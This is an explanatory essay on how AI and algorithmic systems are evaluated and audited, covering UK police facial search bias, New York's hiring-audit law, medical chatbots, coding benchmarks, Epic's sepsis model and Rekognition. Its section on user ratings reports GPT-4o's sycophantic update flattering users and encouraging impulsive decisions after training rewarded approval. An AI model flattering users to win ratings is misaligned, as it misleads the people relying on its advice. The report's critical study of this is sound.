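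The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold forces use now. According to the Home Office summary, searches at the operational setting succeed over 99% of the time when the right person is in the database. The laboratory's table suggests that this corresponds to a threshold of about 0.80 or lower. At those thresholds, at least 9.9% of searches for Black women who were not in the database gave a false match. In its summary, the Home Office describes the bias as arising in "a limited set of circumstances". This may mean searches for people who are not in the database, but those make up most searches on either of the estimates above.

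The Home Office's main defence is that people check every match. The results count as intelligence, not evidence, and an operator and an investigating officer must both review a match before anyone acts on it. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches. These checks must remove many false matches, but the National Physical Laboratory did not test them, so its results do not show how many remain or whether operators reject them equally well for every group. No one knows how many people officers have questioned because of a false match. The elected officials who oversee police forces in England and Wales attributed the lack of known harm to luck more than design in the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners' *APCC statement on facial recognition evaluation report*.

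The test was itself a service to customers. A Home Office minister explained in a written answer to Parliament, *Police* (Jones, 2025), that the ministry, as the system's provider, had commissioned it so that the forces using the system could assure themselves that they were meeting their legal duty on equality. The forces saw the findings and could argue about the threshold, but the people in the database couldn't because they didn't know there was an issue. Another minister's answer, *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), states that initial findings reached the Home Office between March and October 2024, and that ministers first heard of the bias in that October. The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, learned of it only about a week before 5 December 2025, when it published its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).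 It called the delay "disappointing", given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

Jones (2026), in *Police*, told Parliament that the government has since asked the police inspectorate to find out whether the bias affected anyone. The government has also bought a replacement algorithm. The police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, and the company told Biometric Update that upgrades had greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*).

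In December 2025 the Home Office planned to begin operational tests of the replacement early in 2026. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), published on 4 November, says police forces can start to adopt it in 2027. In the same announcement, the Home Office promises a law requiring independent tests for bias, and a watchdog that could seek a court injunction against a force that breaks the rules.

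It also describes the new algorithm as "without bias", a stronger claim than the ministry's earlier statement that forces could use it at settings with no significant variation between groups. When the researchers tested the old software at a threshold of 0.85, the false match rate was 1.2% for Black women and zero for white women, but they judged the differences in false matches too small to be statistically significant. Only about 60 Black women took part, and a larger test might have found the same difference significant. A standard of "no significant difference" is therefore easier to meet when the test is small. Setting a maximum acceptable gap and a minimum number of people from each group in advance would avoid this.

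### Hiring tools in New York City

The police forces could see how their threshold affected different groups, but employers who buy software to screen job applicants may never check this, so New York City requires them to. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use such tools to have them examined for bias by an independent auditor every year, to post the results and to notify candidates.

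The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, for each racial or ethnic group and for combinations of the two. AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, from a company that sells these audits, gives the formula:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the group with the highest rate

Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women, and passes 120 of the men and 63 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 30% and 21%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.21/0.30, or 0.70.

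The employer must publish the 0.70 ratio but can keep using the tool. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio and does not require employers to act on a low one. Under the four-fifths rule in federal guidelines, 0.70 would be a warning, but that rule is not part of the city's law.

The city's law omits a pass mark for a legal reason. Other laws already ban discrimination in hiring, and under federal law an employer can sometimes defend a tool that selects fewer women by showing that it measures something the job requires, which an impact ratio cannot establish. The city's law relies on disclosure instead. Applicants can avoid an employer with bad figures, and a lawyer or an enforcement agency can ask for an explanation. This depends on whether people can find the figures and whether applicants have other employers to go to.

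The required measure can also miss disparities at the top of the ranking, which matter to applicants and to employers who want a short list. When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the city's rules require the auditor to compare the share of each group that scores above the median. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, meaning the two groups have equal rates. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 scorers and 80 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

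Local Law 144 requires that auditors have not helped to use, develop or distribute the tool and have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. It does not stop the employer or vendor from choosing the auditor and paying for the audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who have carried out these audits, would let auditors take fees from the companies they audit if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing. It also argues that an effective audit must reach an outcome, such as a pass or a fail, against public criteria. The criteria it describes for Local Law 144 include how a company assesses its tool for unequal impact, so an auditor could pass a company that had properly measured a large disparity.

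Auditors have difficulties besides who pays them. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners who worked with the law and concluded that it had failed to create an effective audit system. Industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their own tools exempt, and auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common each problem is, but the interviewees had direct experience of the system, and some earned money from it.

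For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires, as job applicants might. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and the rules apply only if the tool plays a large enough part in the decision, which the employer judges for itself. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Employers also have a reason to decide that they are exempt, since publishing a low ratio could invite a discrimination claim.

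*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) found limits on what even the published audits can reveal about discrimination. Some of these limits come from the city's rules. Employers can sometimes rely on an audit that pools data from several companies, so an applicant may be reading about the tool's average effect at other companies. The ratios also leave out applicants who did not state their sex or race, and the auditor only has to report how many there were.

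The city could have made up for some of this by enforcing the law strictly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law up to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, as *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports.

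The department had received only two complaints in two years, but some may not have reached it. The Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls about the law to the city's complaint line, and operators sent only three to the right place. Applicants also often don't know that an employer has used AI to screen them, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including staff training and checks that don't wait for a complaint. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

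All of these audits take the employer's goal as given. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) argues that auditors should also ask who chose the goal, who gains from it and who is harmed by the errors. Its example is software that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. The software predicted how much each patient would cost, which is easy to measure and matters to whoever pays the bills. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. When researchers replaced cost with a closer measure of medical need, the share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

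An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted costs accurately would have passed it. Ragnedda and Ruiu anticipate the objection that auditors should assess systems and leave policy to others. They agree that auditors should not make policy, but want them to report who did. This seems a modest request. In New York, it would mean asking employers what their tools predict. A tool trained to find people who resemble current staff could select men and women at equal rates and still reject capable applicants from both groups.

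### When users reward the wrong answers

A user's approval is not a safe criterion for judging a chatbot, even though the user is often the person its answers affect, as OpenAI learned in April 2025.

OpenAI had updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company's account of what followed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a model that was overly agreeable, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after finishing the release.

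OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but no evaluation before the launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the positive results, which it later said was the wrong decision.

User approval had also influenced the training. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding responses that score well on several signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Because both training and testing relied partly on user approval, the tests were unlikely to catch a fault that the training had encouraged.

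OpenAI then added measurements of sycophancy to its launch process and said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when user trials went well. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and to let some users try new versions early. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to below 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. OpenAI used its own prompts and definition of sycophancy, so the figures are better evidence of improvement than of how often ordinary users get a sycophantic answer.

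An experiment outside OpenAI tested more directly whether people's ratings match their interests. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025) first found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than human advisers did. It then reported experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

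A developer that compared the two kinds of reply by user ratings would therefore have chosen the one that left people less willing to make up after a quarrel. This didn't necessarily harm them, since some people in a quarrel are in the right and should not apologise. But the replies made people surer of themselves whether or not they were in the right, and someone reading flattering advice can't easily tell that a franker adviser would have disagreed.

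A developer that overrules its users for their own good, on the other hand, may simply be imposing its own taste. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, many users protested that they missed the older model's warmth, and within days the company restored that model for paying customers. One way to tell whether a developer is protecting users or imposing its taste would be to ask them for a second rating some weeks later, when they know how the advice turned out.

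### What customers say in reply

Police forces and employers can argue, with some truth, that they know how they use a system better than an outside auditor does. The test of the police software used clear photographs and a database about a hundredth the size of the real one. Only the forces could see how the higher threshold affected searches with the pictures they had. They would have learned little from a national test about whether old security footage still produced useful matches.

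Customers can know what they want to use a tool for without understanding the tool itself. In 2026 the UK's biometrics commissioner, William Webster, warned that some police forces were buying biometric and AI tools without fully understanding them, according to Police Professional's *Police buying biometric technology 'without understanding it'* (2026). Employers in New York are in a similar position when a vendor holds the data and arranges the audit.

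Customers also have legal duties, which give them a reason to care about people who aren't customers. Police forces that use the search software are subject to the equality duty, and an employer can face a discrimination claim over a tool that somebody else built. That reason is weaker when the people affected cannot discover what happened. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected them is unlikely to sue, and a person whose photograph keeps appearing in searches may never find out. The equality duty requires public bodies to have "due regard" to equality, so they must consider the bias, but it does not set a maximum error rate.

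The strongest argument for a low match threshold is that a higher one can hide a correct match, which may leave an attacker free. Police use these searches to identify people suspected of rape and other serious crimes. A force that asks for more leads is partly speaking for the victims, who are not customers either. In 2025 the police inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" facial searches and to run one before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Anyone who thinks missing an attacker is much worse than wrongly listing a name should want a low threshold, according to the formula for weighing DNA errors.

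But this argument supports counting correct leads, while the forces complained about losing leads, whether correct or not. Officers lose time checking false matches, and Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition, told Wilding and Boffey that incorrect matches divert police resources as well as harming the people wrongly identified. Even a force concerned only with its own interests would want to know how many of its 56 leads were right.

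Forces ran more than half a million of these searches between 2018 and 2024, and some of the investigations must have confirmed a suspect. Police could rerun the searches from those investigations at several thresholds and publish how many correct matches each threshold misses and how many people from each group it wrongly lists. They might still prefer the lower threshold, but the people in the database could then see what the police were asking them to accept.

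## Tests run under conditions that users do not meet

A test result can mislead people even when everyone agrees on the pass mark. In one experiment, researchers gave three chatbots a full written description of each medical case, and each chatbot recognised a relevant illness in at least 90% of cases. If a health service, its doctors and its patients had all agreed on a 90% pass mark, all three chatbots would have passed. But when members of the public worked through the same cases with the chatbots' help, fewer than 35% of their answers named a relevant illness.

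In *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) explain that a result under one condition does not carry over to others. Software that recognises objects in blurred photographs may still fail in fog. Anyone who claims a system is reliable therefore has to state the conditions as well as the acceptable level of performance.

Five choices connect a test to the way people will use a system. For a chatbot that answers medical exam questions, they look like this:

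| Choice | In the test | At home |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Showing the knowledge a doctor needs | Deciding whether to seek care |
| Inputs | A complete case written by an expert | Whatever the person thinks to mention |
| Human operator | A researcher with a fixed prompt | Someone with no medical training |
| Settings | A list of possible answers and no follow-up | An open conversation |
| Outcome measured | Whether the chatbot picks the right answer | Whether the person does the right thing |

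Examiners wrote the medical questions to test whether doctors know enough to practise, and researchers chose the prompt and the settings. Neither group considered what a worried person would type. Two of the DNA laboratories similarly gave STRmix the true number of contributors instead of having their operators estimate it.

Tests often fail to reflect the conditions users meet because most examine a model rather than everything around it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count in which more than 57% of responsible AI measures applied to the model and only 3% to the full system. Aviation auditors, by contrast, look for faults at the level where they would occur, so finding a fault that involves the whole aircraft requires testing the whole aircraft.

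### Medical advice from a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the 2024 experiment with the three chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to use one of the three models or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or a trusted website. Each group gave 600 answers.

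| Share that included a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

People without a chatbot named a relevant condition 47% of the time, more often than people who used one, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The models alone chose the right next step in 56.3% of cases on average. Participants who used them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as those without a chatbot.

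The drop between the first two rows arose largely because participants gave the models incomplete information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Only seven of those 16 participants mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, but the model's advice to one was to seek emergency care and to the other was to lie down in a dark room.

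The next drop occurred because participants often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had chosen at random. Scoring explains some of the drop, because one correct condition was enough and participants listed fewer conditions than the models, 1.33 on average. But the control group was scored the same way and still did better.

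Medical licensing exams test what examiners expect of a doctor, yet developers often use the results as evidence that a model is safe to release. To check whether exam results would have predicted users' low scores, Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 licensing-exam questions about the same medical conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%.

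Simulated patients were not a good substitute either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than real people did. Its results also varied much less, and in 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never. Their success at identifying the condition in a given scenario was unrelated to real people's success.

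Testing with real people need not cost much. Participants were paid £2.25 each, about £2,900 in total, though the researchers also needed seven doctors and much of their own time. But the participants were not ill and had little to lose by giving a wrong answer. The University of Oxford (2026) compared the testing that medical chatbots need with clinical trials for new medicines, which would cost far more. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of that kind with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two health centres, in which a chatbot took patients' histories and wrote reports for the specialists.

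The three models in the Oxford experiment are now well out of date. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether users would benefit. Later evidence is mixed, and little of it repeats their comparison.

One dispute about newer models concerns the form of the test. Ramaswamy and colleagues, in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found that OpenAI's health chatbot recommended too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. They required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, replied that people do not use chatbots in this way. They tested several models on an asthma case of their own. Three of the models chose the emergency option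 in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words.

Their larger experiment, which gave six models the four emergency cases behind the 52% figure, complicated that reply. The models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers with the original format and in 50% with a patient-style message and a free-text answer. All the answers in that 50% recommended same-day care, which the judges scored as less urgent than going to the emergency department immediately. Many answers also told the patient to go at once if some further symptom appeared, but a single-message test cannot show whether the patient would have checked for it.

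The reply from Fraile Navarro and colleagues is good evidence that a test's format can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. It does not rebut Bean and colleagues, because it involved no human users.

Developers have also tried to help users give fuller information. In a randomised study, *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) found that people rated a chatbot as more helpful when it asked for missing details before answering. Asking for details addresses the first of the losses in Oxford, but a high rating does not show that people reached the right decision.

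In a newer study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study had no comparison group, and patients at home would not have a physician watching. A closer successor to the Oxford experiment is Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. In that completed trial, 6,360 people used either the DeepSeek chatbot or a search engine.

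### Code that passes its tests

A programmer can often ask a coding agent to try again when it gets something wrong, so the programmer is less exposed to its errors than a patient would be. The people who maintain the software still have to work with the code the agent writes.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. As the research group Epoch AI describes it, a model receives the code from before the fix and a description of the problem. Software then tests the model's change. Tests that failed before the original fix should now pass, and tests that passed before should still pass. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI have regularly cited the scores to show their models' progress, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

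A project's maintainers may reject a change that passes the tests because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or breaks something the tests do not cover. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them. A "PR" (pull request) is a proposed change, and merging it into "main" means accepting it into the project's official code.

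METR also gave the maintainers 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR used that rate as a human baseline and divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. A model with a 34% approval rate, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still about 24 percentage points lower than the automated ones, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that had passed automated grading. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, but others did not fix the problem or broke other code. A manager who took an automated score of 60% to mean that an agent could finish 60% of the team's tasks would expect too much of it.

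The agents had one attempt and no feedback, which put them at a disadvantage to human programmers, who can usually revise a change after review. However, METR made the comparison easier for the agents by asking maintainers to overlook missing tests. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR did not claim that the gap reflects a lasting limit on what agents can do.

The automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that programmers wrote them to check one particular change, so a different but correct solution may fail. METR found little sign of this. Maintainers reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests and found that a valid one had been rejected on only one of 27 problems. Either way, the tests reflect what the programmer who made the original fix thought worth checking, and that programmer was not trying to define acceptable work for an AI agent.

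In October 2026 Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that grades code changes on whether a maintainer would merge them. This criterion is much closer to what a software team needs. In November Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison, but the score is hard to interpret without a human baseline. It would be 72% of the human rate if maintainers accepted 68% of human changes for the same tasks, the rate in METR's study, and about half the human rate if they accepted every human change.

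The main cost of a fairer test is paying maintainers for their time. METR paid its reviewers by the hour, with a bonus for reviews that their peers considered good, and would need new reviews for every new model. An automated test, once written, needs only computing time. Maintainers' standards may also change as they get used to reviewing AI-written code, so this year's approvals might not be comparable with next year's.

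### Epic's sepsis alerts

Hospitals had a similar problem with software meant to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large US supplier of electronic health records, built a model that calculates a risk score from a patient's record and can alert staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the Epic Sepsis Model, although few outsiders had tested it.

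In Epic's documents, its sepsis prediction model had an AUC of between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

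At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model would have produced an alert during 6,971 of the hospital stays. Only 843 of those patients (12%) had sepsis. The model missed another 1,709 patients with sepsis, or 67% of all cases. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly. Alerts about these patients matter most to a doctor, because an alert about a patient already under treatment adds little.

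Much of the difference from Epic's figures probably came from how each party defined success. Epic had defined sepsis partly through billing codes and clinicians' actions, so its model could do well by detecting that somebody was already treating the patient. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model's AUC was 0.87 when they included scores from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When they used only scores from before clinicians began to suspect sepsis, the model did about as well as chance.

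Epic responded to the 2021 study by saying that Wong and colleagues had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer should before using it. This is a fair point about the threshold, but changing the threshold would not improve the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients across all thresholds. Hospitals that had relied on Epic's figures also had no easy way to know how much tuning the model would need.

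The model could still be useful in some settings. In a randomised trial at the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues showed its alerts to emergency doctors and pharmacists for one group of patients. Those patients typically received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours for the others. This does not contradict the Michigan results for a whole hospital, because the trial tested the model and the staff together, in one department with a pharmacist ready to act.

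Epic revised the model in 2022, according to the health news site STAT. The new version used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relied less on clinicians' orders, and Epic advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. A hospital can do a first check fairly cheaply by running the software in the background and comparing its scores with later diagnoses, but this requires analysts, and small hospitals may have none. A trial like MetroHealth's costs more but can show whether alerts change treatment.

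### Amazon's confidence setting

In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, to compare photographs of all 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. People of colour made up about 39% of the false matches but 20% of Congress.

The ACLU had left the service's confidence setting at its default of 80%. Amazon replied that this was suitable for recognising everyday objects or sorting social media photographs, but that police should use 99%. Amazon ran its own comparison with a database of more than 850,000 faces and reported no false matches at 99%. The setting is the minimum similarity score that the service counts as a match, so 80% does not mean that a match has an 80% chance of being right.

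The ACLU's and Amazon's tests could both be accurate, because the ACLU's applied to police officers who used the software's default settings and Amazon's to officers who followed the company's advice. There was little evidence of how officers actually used the software. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, one of the service's best-known police customers, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a similarity threshold. Its officers looked at the five most similar faces, however weak the resemblance.

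That practice makes Amazon's test a poor guide to what the sheriff's office would see. The ACLU's test is not a good guide either, because a deputy who looks at five faces knows that at least four are wrong and may reject all of them. Neither test had a person check the matches. Amazon's result also didn't show how many correct matches police would lose at 99%. The UK forces' reversal of a higher threshold shows why such losses could lead police to ignore the advice.

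Members of Congress and the public relied on the ACLU's result in arguing about police use of the technology, while Amazon used its own to reassure customers. The ACLU said its test cost $12.33. A fairer test would need police to supply photographs from closed cases in which they know the right answer, and researchers to watch officers use the software as they normally do. That would take months of work and require access that only the police can give. Amazon suspended police use of the service in 2020. It could also have changed the default for police accounts, which would have brought ordinary use closer to the conditions of its own test.

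### The case for narrow tests

Researchers have good reasons to test a system without its users. People differ in skill and attention, so a test that includes them needs many participants to give a clear result. If the result is bad, it may be hard to tell whether the software, the instructions or the users are at fault. With a fixed set of questions, every model gets the same task, and another laboratory can repeat the test later.

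The Oxford experiment itself depended on a narrow test. Bean and colleagues tested the models alone as well as with participants, so they could trace most of the failure to the conversation. If they had measured only the participants' answers, they might have concluded that the models knew too little medicine. The asthma test that required a letter as the answer worked in a similar way, since Fraile Navarro and colleagues could change the answer format and keep everything else the same.

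Safety is another reason to start with a narrow test. It would be unsafe to give people with chest pain an untested chatbot just to make a test realistic, so Bean and colleagues used written scenarios and recommended more realistic tests only once a model does well on them. Benchmarks are also still useful for comparing models, according to METR, even though they can't directly show how much work an agent will complete.

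These arguments support using narrow tests early and often, but not treating a pass as permission to release a system to the public. Developers can also learn a lot from realistic use before running a full trial. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations and found how often people leave out important symptoms.

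## The arguments over whose expectations should count

More realistic tests would produce better figures, but someone would still have to decide whether the figures were good enough. Measurement scientists, accountants and philosophers have proposed different people to make that decision. Some would leave it to whoever uses the result, or to an auditor's intended readers. Others would leave it to the people a mistake would harm, or have everyone concerned negotiate a standard.

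### Leaving it to the informed user

A general statement that a method is reliable doesn't help much in judging a particular use of it. Butler and colleagues describe a proficiency test in which analysts interpreted a four-person DNA mixture with missing alleles. The analysts counted from three to five contributors, and their likelihood ratios ranged from 10^2 to 10^28. Seven results wrongly excluded a true contributor. Some of the spread arose because the analysts used different programs and compared different explanations.

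Other samples cause much less disagreement. A comparison of eight laboratories by Boodoosingh and colleagues (2024), cited in the NIST review, suggests that results mostly agree once each person has contributed at least 100 to 150 picograms of DNA (a picogram is a trillionth of a gram). A lawyer who knows how much DNA the client supposedly left can therefore ask whether the software is reliable for that amount, rather than whether it works in general.

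Butler and colleagues conclude that the provider of a result should explain what it means, but that "only an informed user" can decide whether it is reliable enough for their purpose. The same person can fill both roles at different times. An analyst choosing software is a user of the developer's information, but later becomes a provider of information to the court, where the users are the judge, jurors, lawyers and defendant. Including the defendant is a broad use of the term, since a defendant never operates the software, but it follows from defining users as people who have to decide whether to trust a result.

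Most of these people cannot become informed, because laboratories publish so little of their validation data. Several laboratories told the NIST team that accreditors had already examined their studies, and invited the team to examine them privately too. The team declined, writing that this would only replace "trust the laboratory" with "trust the NIST authors who have looked at the laboratory data".

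Their remedy is for laboratories to publish validation data in a standard format. Researchers who use digital PCR, a method of measuring small amounts of DNA, already do something similar. When they submit a paper, they complete a checklist of experimental details and explain anything they have left out. A defence expert could use a checklist like that to look for test samples resembling the one in the case.

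Publishing fuller data would not settle everything. Butler and colleagues had hoped to assess how reliable mixture interpretation is overall. They gave up on doing so for likelihood ratios, largely because no true ratio exists to compare them with, and they say fuller public data would not have changed that. Better data also wouldn't give everyone the same power to act on it. A laboratory manager who dislikes a program's error rates can buy another program, while a defendant can only ask a judge to exclude the result. Butler and colleagues raise but do not answer the question "whose purpose matters?" when a laboratory, an officer of the court and a software provider disagree about whether a method is fit for purpose.

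### Leaving it to the readers of the audit report

Accountants have a more definite answer. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for accountants who check things other than past financial statements, requires each engagement to involve at least three parties. The responsible party answers for whatever is being checked, such as a company's environmental record. The practitioner checks it. The intended users are the people the practitioner expects to use the report, and the work is meant to increase their confidence.

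Before accepting the job, the practitioner has to establish that the criteria are suitable. Suitable criteria are:

- relevant, so that the results help the intended users to make decisions
- complete, so that they leave out nothing likely to affect those decisions
- reliable, so that different practitioners would reach similar results
- neutral, so that the results are free from bias
- understandable to the intended users.

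The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria, which would rule out the DNA laboratories' "high" and "intuitive". The first two requirements also make it hard to choose criteria without knowing who will rely on the report. A report that gave only an overall error rate might be enough for a manager choosing between two programs, but it would be incomplete for a judge deciding whether to admit a DNA result from a five-person mixture.

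An intended user sometimes wants criteria for a special purpose. For example, an insurer might ask whether a hiring tool keeps a record of every decision. The practitioner can test for that, but has to warn readers that the criteria had a special purpose, and may restrict who can receive or use the report. Otherwise, a job applicant might hear that the tool had passed an audit and assume that it was fair. The accountants' model is attractive because a practitioner who follows it has to think about whose decisions the audit is supposed to help. IAASB also considers an engagement more likely to make sense if those people helped choose the criteria.

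But a person can have a lot at stake in a system without reading a report about it. The people in the British police's photograph database did not know that anyone had found a problem. Even when many people might read a report, the IAASB allows the practitioner to limit the intended users to "major stakeholders with significant and common interests". Police forces and prosecutors might meet that description, but the people they investigate have conflicting interests. Restricting a report stops outsiders from criticising it as well as from misunderstanding it.

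A defender of the model could reply that the law can name the intended users. A legislature could require auditors to write for defendants or job applicants as well as for the organisation that pays. Auditors would then have to find criteria relevant to those people's decisions too. This would work, but the legislature would have decided whose expectations counted before the audit began.

### What the public expects of auditors

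Accountants have also studied what happens when people outside the intended audience rely on an audit. The expectation gap, which Brundage and colleagues also describe, was named in 1974. Later research divided it into parts because auditors breaking the rules and the public expecting the impossible are problems that need different remedies.

Pierce and Kilcommins (1997), in *The Impact of Undergraduate Auditing Modules on the Audit Expectations Gap*, report the best-known division, by Brenda Porter. Porter surveyed interest groups in New Zealand and in 1993 published an analysis of the difference between what society expected of financial auditors and what it thought they did. The DNA examples in this table are only illustrations:

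| Part of the gap | Porter's share | What causes it | How it might arise with DNA software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficient performance | 16% | Auditors do less than existing rules require | A laboratory skips a test that ASB 018 requires |
| Deficient standards | 50% | The rules leave out duties that people can reasonably expect | A laboratory complies with ASB 018 without setting a maximum error rate |
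| Unreasonable expectations | 34% | People expect more than auditors can reasonably provide | A juror thinks validated software is never wrong |

These percentages are for financial auditors in one country and don't show how large each part of the gap would be for AI. But five-sixths of the gap in Porter's survey would have remained even if every auditor had followed the rules, which suggests that better behavior by auditors would not be enough to close it.

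According to Quick's review of research on the gap, the auditing profession has blamed it on users and the public misunderstanding what an audit is. Education can correct some of this misunderstanding. Pierce and Kilcommins gave questionnaires to about 400 students at the start and end of an academic year. Those who had studied auditing misunderstood the rules significantly less by the end, while the other groups showed no significant improvement.

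However, teaching students that auditors have no duty to search for a certain kind of fraud does not tell them whether auditors should have that duty. Prem Sikka and colleagues argued in 1992 that the profession, by relying on education, was trying to close the gap on its own terms. In 1988 the Canadian Institute of Chartered Accountants had found that the public knew little about auditors' duties but that most of its expectations were reasonable and achievable.

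Ema, Sato and colleagues expect a similar gap for AI in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023). People may want an assurance that a service is safe and always correct, but the auditor could examine only the company's internal controls. Explaining this limit would reduce the misunderstanding, but people could still reasonably ask why nobody had tested the service.

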